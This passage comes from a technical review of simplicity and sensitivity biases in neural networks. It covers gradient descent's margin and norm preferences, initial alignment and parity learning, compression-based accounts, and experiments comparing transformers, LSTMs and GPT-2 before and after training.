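Other theories describe which solutions gradient descent approaches. *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (2025) cites two of the main results. Soudry and colleagues proved that, when a linear classifier can separate the classes, gradient descent on the usual classification loss gradually approaches the separating boundary with the largest margin. Lyu and Li proved a weaker result for networks whose output scales with their weights, such as ReLU networks without biases. For these networks, gradient descent approaches a solution to the problem of maximising the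 margin, but that solution may be only locally optimal.

The mechanism is easiest to see with the loss $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the size of a correct output. An example with $m=1$ contributes about seven times as much to the gradient as one with $m=3$. As training continues, the weights grow and the outputs grow with them. Once both outputs are five times larger, the first example contributes about 22,000 times as much as the second. Training then depends almost entirely on the examples closest to the decision boundary and pushes the boundary away from them.

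When gradient descent trains a linear model on squared error, starting with all weights at zero, it finds the fit with the smallest weights. For example, if the only training example requires $w_1+2w_2=5$, every gradient step moves the weights along $(1,2)$, so training from $(0,0)$ ends at $(1,2)$, the solution closest to zero. Training from $(4,0)$ ends at $(4.2,\,0.4)$, which is almost twice as far from zero. The preference for small weights therefore depends on the initialisation as well as on gradient descent.

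Part of each preference is already present without training:

- **Small norm.** Training only the last layer of a very wide network gives, on average, the same predictions as conditioning the random network's Gaussian process on the data. Those predictions are also the fit with the smallest norm, as measured by that kernel. So in this case the prior over functions and the norm account give the same answer.
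- **Large margin.** Random ReLU networks already keep a typical input well away from the boundary, as De Palma and colleagues proved, and SGD increased the margin further in Peleg and Hein's experiments.
- **Low rank.** A product of many random matrices is often dominated by a few directions, so a deep untrained network can respond to its inputs in only a few ways. The individual weight matrices are not low-rank at the start, and training can change that. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that, along the best route away from very small weights, the strongest direction in layer $\ell$ is at least $\ell^{1/4}$ times as strong as any other. At layer 16 that is a factor of two.

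Margins do not fully explain which features trained networks use. According to *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Shah and colleagues trained networks on data that could be classified using either of two features. One feature separated the classes with a single straight cut, and the other divided them into three alternating slabs. The networks relied more on the first, even when it had the smaller margin. The margin theorems describe the limit of very long training, and a network may come to rely on a feature long before then.

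### Parity and initial overlap

Suppose that a target is the parity of 25 inputs out of 50, and the network has to discover which 25. Xu and colleagues explain the difficulty of parity by its high frequencies. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2022), in *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed*, give a more specific reason, which is that random networks barely overlap with such a target. A simple measure of overlap is

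$$A(F)=\mathbb E_\theta\Big[\big(\mathbb E_x[f_\theta(x)\,F(x)]\big)^2\Big].$$

The inner average measures the correlation between one random network and the target $F$ over all inputs. This correlation is squared so that positive and negative values don't cancel in the outer average, which is over random weights.

Their theorem concerns fully connected networks with independent random weights and targets with yes-or-no inputs. If the initial alignment is smaller than one over any polynomial in the number of inputs, gradient descent with a little random noise can't learn the target in a polynomial number of steps, because the noise hides the little information that the gradients carry about the target. The theorem shows that alignment is necessary for efficient learning, but not that it is sufficient.

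For a product of $k$ inputs coded as −1 and 1, $A(F)$ is exactly the eigenvalue of the random network's kernel. This gives a bound for the parity of 25 inputs out of 50. There are about $1.3\times10^{14}$ ways to choose the 25 inputs, and a random MLP overlaps equally with all of them because its inputs are interchangeable. If the network's average squared output is 1, the overlaps add up to at most 1, so each is at most about $8\times10^{-15}$.

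Raising the preferred complexity does not solve this problem, because functions with similar complexity scores can have almost nothing in common. The random functions of the deep erf network are about as complex as the parity target, but they are spread evenly over the $2^{49}$ products of an odd number of inputs, so their overlap with any one product is only $2\times10^{-15}$.

Overlap is therefore the better predictor of whether gradient descent can start learning. It could also explain why networks in the five-bit experiments learned to copy one bit more easily than to tell whether two bits were equal. With inputs coded as −1 and 1, copying a bit means outputting a single input, while testing equality means outputting the product of two. Random networks usually overlap less with the product, and networks with S-shaped activation functions and no biases don't overlap with it at all.

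The difficulty depends on how many inputs the parity involves. If only three of 50 inputs are relevant, there are 19,600 possible parities, so the overlap need not be tiny. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites a proof that two-layer networks can efficiently learn parities of a few inputs with a form of SGD that uses only the sign of each gradient. The theorem concerns how the difficulty grows with the number of inputs, so it is also consistent with the success of small networks on seven-bit parity.

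Complexity has the practical advantage that researchers can measure it in an untrained network without knowing the target. To calculate the overlap, they need the target itself, or at least enough labelled examples to estimate a very small correlation.

### How much data a complex feature needs

None of these theories directly predicts when more data will make a network abandon a simple feature for a complex one. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a way to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The total cost of a model $p$ for $N$ examples is

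$$J(p)=L(p)+N\,h(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model and $h(p)$ is the average number of further bits needed for each label. A complex model is worth its higher fixed cost once

$$N>\frac{L_{\text{complex}}-L_{\text{simple}}}{h_{\text{simple}}-h_{\text{complex}}}.$$

If the simple model takes 100 bits plus 0.8 bits per label, and the complex one takes 1,100 bits plus 0.3 bits per label, the switch from the simple model to the complex one happens at 2,000 examples.

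One experiment trained networks to tell from an image whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. In one version, the digit's colour gave the right answer 75% of the time and its shape always did. Networks relied on colour when they had few training examples and on shape when they had more.

In another version, shape predicted the correct answer only 85% of the time. Colour combined with a pattern along the edge of the image always gave the correct answer, but the network had to memorise how each of 100 patterns changed the meaning of the colour. Networks relied on shape when trained on a moderate amount of data and switched to colour and the edge patterns when given more. If shape is the feature that still works on new kinds of image, the extra data made the networks less reliable.

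Marty and colleagues varied the reliability of the features and the number of patterns, and found a correlation of 0.976 between the predicted and observed switching points. The theory predicts a sudden switch because it assumes that each model uses only one type of feature, but the networks switched gradually. All the experiments used one small MLP design.

The prediction also relies on many training runs. To estimate $L(p)$, Marty and colleagues trained networks on growing sets of examples in which only one feature was informative. They then added up the extra errors, in bits, that the networks made before learning it. A feature is simple in this sense if the network learns it from few examples. This method predicts how features compete from how networks learn each one separately, but it doesn't explain why colour is easier than shape, which could be due to the prior over functions, gradient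 descent or both.

The theory is compatible with a prior over functions. If $L(p)$ is the negative logarithm of a function's prior probability, the function with the shortest description is also the one with the highest posterior probability under Bayes' rule. Preferred complexity alone can't predict when the switch will happen.

### Predictions when one factor changes

| Account | Architecture | Larger initial weights | Optimiser | More training data |
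|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural redshift | Trained networks keep the order of complexity seen before training | Little change for ReLU; more complex for tanh and sine | Order of architectures stays the same | No specific prediction |
| Spectral bias in wide networks | Changes the eigenvalues, and so which modes are fast | Relative speeds stay the same for ReLU without biases; more equal for erf | Derived for gradient descent; others may change the speeds | Fast modes are better determined by the data |
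| Learning in stages | Changes what one unit can compute | Stages become weaker or disappear | Muon learns patterns together | Depends on the strengths of the patterns, not just the number of examples |
| Large margin or small norm | Changes which functions need small weights | Can leave a solution with larger weights | Can change which solution training reaches | Adds constraints that the solution must satisfy |
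| Initial alignment | Efficient learning needs enough overlap with the target | Matters if it changes the overlap | Proved for noisy gradient descent | Does not replace missing overlap |
| Compression | Changes the cost of each feature | Matters only through those costs | Matters only through those costs | Complex features replace simple ones at a predictable point |

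## Does the claim hold for transformers and language models?

Most of the networks discussed so far are MLPs or image classifiers, but language models are transformers. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or other symbols) through alternating attention layers and small MLPs. In an attention layer, each position takes a weighted average of information from other positions, while the MLPs process each position separately. A language model uses the result to score every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token, and writes text one token at a time.

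The components of a transformer have opposite effects on complexity, so the net effect has to be measured. Attention multiplies internal values by one another, as gating does, and gating made random MLPs more complex. Residual connections and layer normalisation made random MLPs simpler.

### Text from an untrained GPT-2

Teney and colleagues measured the complexity of the output of an untrained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. For each of 1,000 sequences, they drew new random weights from the default distribution, gave the network one random token, and let it add 100 more, always choosing the highest-scoring token. They applied the LZ measure to each resulting list of token numbers and averaged the results.

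The standard design, with 12 blocks and GELU, produced fairly simple sequences. Replacing GELU with ReLU made them simpler, while SELU, tanh and sine made them more complex. Gaussian activations gave low complexity when the scaling factor in layer normalisation was small, but higher complexity than most of the others when it was large. Increasing this factor generally raised complexity, and extra depth magnified the differences between activation functions and between scales.

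Teney and colleagues conclude that transformers inherit their bias from the same components as MLPs. The match is good, but SELU behaved like ReLU in the MLP survey and like tanh in GPT-2. Teney and colleagues cannot explain the "shoulders" in the curves for SELU, tanh and sine, but they suggest a link with negative outputs, which these three functions produce most.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) had already reported the basic result in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They used random GPT-2 networks to generate sequences of ten tokens, each a 0 or a 1. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest pattern that produces it by repetition, so 0000000000 has complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. Only four of the 1,024 possible sequences have a complexity of 1 or 2, so fair coin flips would produce one of them 0.4% of the time. In random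 GPT-2 networks, simple sequences were exponentially more likely than complex ones.

Goldblum and colleagues also generated 100,000 longer sequences, of 100 tokens each, which were simpler on average than uniformly random ones. This doesn't show that the bias towards simplicity is strong, because even a slight tendency to repeat would be detectable in a sample this large. The experiments with different activation functions and scales are more informative, because they show that the simplicity of the text depends on the architecture.

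### Simple text and simple functions

These scores describe generated text, whereas neural redshift is about the function that a network computes. For a language model, that function takes a context and returns the next token. Teney and colleagues expect a simple function to produce a lot of repetition, which is plausible, but the two can come apart in both directions:

- The rule "add 1 to the last token's number" is very simple. It produces 100 different tokens in a row, which gives the highest possible LZ score.
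- A function could return token 7 whenever the last token is 7, and behave erratically on all other contexts. Once the text reached a 7 it would repeat that token forever and get a low score.

Always choosing the top-scoring token makes loops more likely, because there is no randomness to break them. GPT-2's design may also make repetition more likely. It uses the same table of numbers to represent incoming tokens and to score candidates for the next one, and residual connections carry the last token's representation through to the output, so that token tends to score highly as the next one. An untrained GPT-2 could therefore repeat itself even if its function varied greatly between contexts.

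Still, the procedure does not automatically produce this repetition. If every token had a randomly chosen successor among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens, only about one sequence in ten would return to an earlier token within 100 steps. So the experiment shows that randomly initialised transformers do not behave like randomly chosen functions. It is weaker evidence of how complex those functions are. The published scores are also averages, so they do not show whether complexity clusters around one value, as the first proposition requires.

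Teney and colleagues did not train any of these transformers, so the second and third propositions need other evidence. Training also usually adjusts the scaling factor in layer normalisation, so the level of complexity a transformer is biased towards could change as it learns.

### Transformers and recurrent networks

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compares transformers with LSTMs, both before and after training. LSTMs are an older type of network that reads a sequence one element at a time and updates a memory. The inputs were strings of bits and the output was yes or no, so the researchers could directly examine the function each network computed. They measured sensitivity, $S(f)$, the share of single-bit flips that change the output. It is 1 for parity, about 0.5 for a typical random function,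 and 0.1 for a parity that involves only four of 40 bits.

When Bhattamishra and colleagues drew the weights uniformly between −10 and 10, random transformers had much lower sensitivity than random LSTMs. With the smaller weights that engineers normally use, both had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was only somewhat lower. This roughly fits the survey of MLP components, since transformers contain layer normalisation, which cancels much of the effect of large weights, while LSTMs rely on tanh and similar S-shaped functions. Their own explanation is that random transformers tend to put nearly all their attention on single positions, and earlier theory shows that such networks can compute only functions of low average sensitivity.

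Among ten million small random LSTMs, about one in 30,000 computed parity on five bits, more than 60,000 times the rate for functions picked uniformly at random. None of ten million random transformers computed it.

They trained both types of network on 1,000 randomly labelled 40-bit strings until the networks made no errors. The transformers consistently ended with lower sensitivity than the LSTMs, as they had before training. The order therefore held, as the second proposition predicts, on data that left the labels of almost all possible inputs undetermined. However, the comparison covers only two architectures, which differ in many ways besides preferred complexity.

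The two types also succeeded on different targets. With 30,000 training examples, transformers learned the parity of four bits out of 40, while LSTMs fitted the training examples perfectly but did little better than guessing on new ones. On the parity of all 40 bits, LSTMs generalised well and transformers struggled even to fit the data. Each type did better on the target closer to the sensitivity it is biased towards, which fits the third proposition. But an LSTM can compute full parity by updating a single remembered bit, so its design also suits this task, regardless of any complexity score. Bhattamishra and colleagues say that low sensitivity does not directly explain the transformers' success on four-bit parity.

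Transformers also reached perfect accuracy on clean test data when 5% to 20% of the training labels were flipped, although some began to memorise the wrong labels after much longer training. But they overfitted when given only 1,000 examples of the four-bit parity, and they did no better than LSTMs on similar tasks with strings of varying length.

### Why sensitive functions are hard to reach

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) traced the low sensitivity to the shape of the weight space. Attention averages over all $n$ positions, so changing one bit typically changes the average by only about $1/n$. To compute parity, the network has to amplify that change until it reverses the answer. It can do this with large weights or with layer normalisation, which divides by the spread of a layer's values and so magnifies small differences when the spread is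 small.

Dividing by a very small number makes the output fragile, because a slight change to the weights can change that number by a large factor. Hahn and Rofin proved that if a sufficiently wide transformer computes a function $f$ with outputs 1 and −1, and someone moves its weights a tiny distance in a random direction, then for long enough inputs

$$\text{average squared change in output}\;\gtrsim\; S(f).$$

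For parity the right-hand side is 1, which is the average squared error of a network that always outputs 0, so the smallest disturbance is enough to make the solution no better than that network. For the majority function, which outputs whichever bit value is more common, $S(f)$ shrinks towards zero as the inputs get longer, so the theorem does not imply that solutions are this fragile.

This result offers one explanation for how transformers behave both before and after training. Sensitive functions occupy little volume in the weight space, so random transformers rarely compute them. Gradient descent also rarely settles on them if it tends to find flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely increase the loss. Teney and colleagues left open whether complex functions sit at isolated points of the weight space or in connected regions. The result partly answers this by showing that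 highly sensitive functions are isolated in transformers with long inputs.

Hahn and Rofin checked the link with random functions of ten bits. They trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs, then recorded the transformers' outputs on all 1,024. The learned functions were less sensitive than the original ones, and the difference was largest with the fewest training examples. They then trained new transformers on every input, using either the learned functions or the originals. The transformers trained on the learned functions reached flatter minima.

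The theorem is about very long inputs and does not describe how training proceeds. It covers transformers in which every position can attend to every other, whereas in GPT-2 each position attends only to itself and earlier ones. It also applies only when the network must answer in one step. A transformer that writes down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on, needs only the previous result and one new bit each time. Hahn and Rofin found that the minima for this step-by-step version stayed flat even for inputs of about 300 bits. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) identifies multiplication, finding a median and deciding whether two points in a graph are connected as other tasks whose sensitivity grows as parity's does. A preference for low complexity therefore limits what a language model learns to do in a single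 step much more than what it can do when it writes out intermediate results.

Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, turned the same idea into a bound on test error. They constructed a transformer by hand for any target that is a sum of $\omega$ parities of $D$ bits each, and showed that its sharpness grows at most in proportion to $\omega D^3$. The bound also applies to a trained network if its weights are no larger and its minimum is no sharper than the construction's. In their experiments, trained networks were below both limits by about two orders of magnitude. For ten parities of two bits each, the bound becomes informative at 8,192 examples, but only if one of its terms is estimated empirically. The fully proved version needs about two billion examples.

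### Noisy inputs and a simpler wrong answer

A strong preference for simple functions can also make a transformer learn the wrong function. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) computed each label from a clean string of bits, then flipped each input bit with probability $p$ before training. The labels were correct for the original inputs but not always for the noisy training inputs. They then tested the networks on clean inputs.

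Transformers did well when the target was a majority over an odd number of bits or a parity. On three majority tasks with 2,000 training examples, the median transformer out of 300 beat the best of 300 LSTMs at modest noise levels. On the parity of four bits out of 20, transformers could learn from noisy inputs, while LSTMs almost never did.

These targets are unusual because the function that generated the labels is also the best way to predict them from noisy inputs. This isn't true of most functions. Suppose a target outputs 1 only if two bits are both 1, and noise flips each bit with probability $p=0.3$. When the noisy input is 11, the chance that the original was also 11 is $0.7^2=0.49$, so 0 is the better guess, as it is for every other input. The best predictor therefore always answers 0, which is right 75% of the time, while the true rule is right 74.5% of the time.

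Peters and colleagues proved that noise usually simplifies the best predictor in this way. For a random function of many bits, its average sensitivity is about

$$\frac1\pi\arccos\!\left(\frac{2p(1-p)}{p^2+(1-p)^2}\right).$$

This is 0.5 without noise, 0.34 at $p=0.2$ and 0.24 at $p=0.3$. They then trained transformers on 3,200 random functions, each depending on a few of ten bits. The transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy data but typically failed on clean data, and did worse the further the best predictor's sensitivity fell below the target's.

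That failure alone doesn't show a simplicity bias, since any learner that fits noisy data well should end up at the best predictor for noisy data. Peters and colleagues therefore built a target for which the true function and a much less sensitive one predict the noisy labels about equally well. It outputs 1 when exactly three or four of eight relevant bits are 1. Transformers moved towards the less sensitive function, and LSTMs memorised the training data. When the researchers added a term to the loss that rewards sensitivity, transformers could learn the true function, but only for a narrow range of strengths. (The paper's abstract describes this term the other way round, as a penalty on high sensitivity.)

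This is good evidence that a preference for low sensitivity determines which function is learned when several fit about equally well. It doesn't show whether the preference comes from the architecture or from training, because the extra term changes what gradient descent optimises. The extra term hardly helped when the simpler function predicted the noisy labels much better than the true one did, as with a majority over four bits.

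### Parity with more data

*Sometimes less is more* compares a small GPT-style transformer with an MLP on parities in which half of the $d$ input bits matter. With 10,000 training steps, the MLP could reliably learn parities up to $d=16$ from 8,000 examples and up to $d=22$ from 80,000. The transformer also managed $d=16$ with 8,000 examples, but additional examples made it worse. *Sometimes less is more* gives these accuracies for the transformer at $d=18$:

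| Training examples | 10,000 steps: training (%) | 10,000 steps: test (%) | Steps in proportion to data: training (%) | Steps in proportion to data: test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3 | 53.7 | 81.7 | 49.4 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 75.7 | 86.7 | 70.5 |
| 24,000 | 59.4 | 54.9 | 79.2 | 61.0 |
| 80,000 | 50.6 | 50.1 | 100 | 100 |

With 2,400 examples and 10,000 steps, the transformer memorised the data. With 80,000 examples it failed to fit even the training set, so its poor test accuracy was due to slow optimisation, not to learning a simple function that fits the data but generalises badly. Training it for 100,000 steps solved the problem at this size. Preferred complexity alone would not have been enough to predict that a larger dataset could slow training so much.

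Compared with the MLP, the transformer was less affected by wrong labels but had more trouble with larger parities. In a harder test, the input contained one parity that always gave the right label and five easier ones that were right only 60% of the time. When every batch contained new examples, so that memorising was useless, the MLP improved but the transformer often did worse. The transformer also failed to learn the reliable parity when that parity was large.

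*Sometimes less is more* attributes this pattern to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers. The comparison can't isolate that cause, because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP and a lower learning rate. Unlike the MLP, it also used weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training), which both discourage memorising wrong labels. The experiments did not measure either network's complexity before training.

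### Language models before and after training

Goldblum and colleagues made the closest comparison for a language model, between random and trained GPT-2 networks. Both favoured simple sequences, the trained ones more strongly, which they attribute to the structure of the training text. MLPs trained on a photograph became more complex instead, so the direction of the change depends on the data as well as the architecture. The GPT-2 comparison also can't show whether training preserves the order of different architectures by complexity, because it covers only one.

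They also tested GPT-3, a larger successor, on number sequences generated by short arithmetic formulas. For example, $(2+i)\times i$ gives 0, 3, 8, 15, .... The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula, and larger versions gave simple sequences higher probabilities. These models were all trained, so the preference for simple sequences could come from the architecture, the training text or both.

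The difference between transformers and LSTMs was less clear on real language than on strings of bits. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained both to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then measured their sensitivity by replacing words at random and counting how often the classification changed. Both became more sensitive during training, but the transformers did not end up less sensitive than the LSTMs.

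Researchers could apply the same word-replacement test to language models by changing one token of a context and recording how often the predicted next token changes. They could repeat this for several activation functions and normalisation scales, before and after training on the same text. The test would measure the function itself instead of the text it generates, and would show whether the order that Teney and colleagues found in untrained GPT-2 persists after training.
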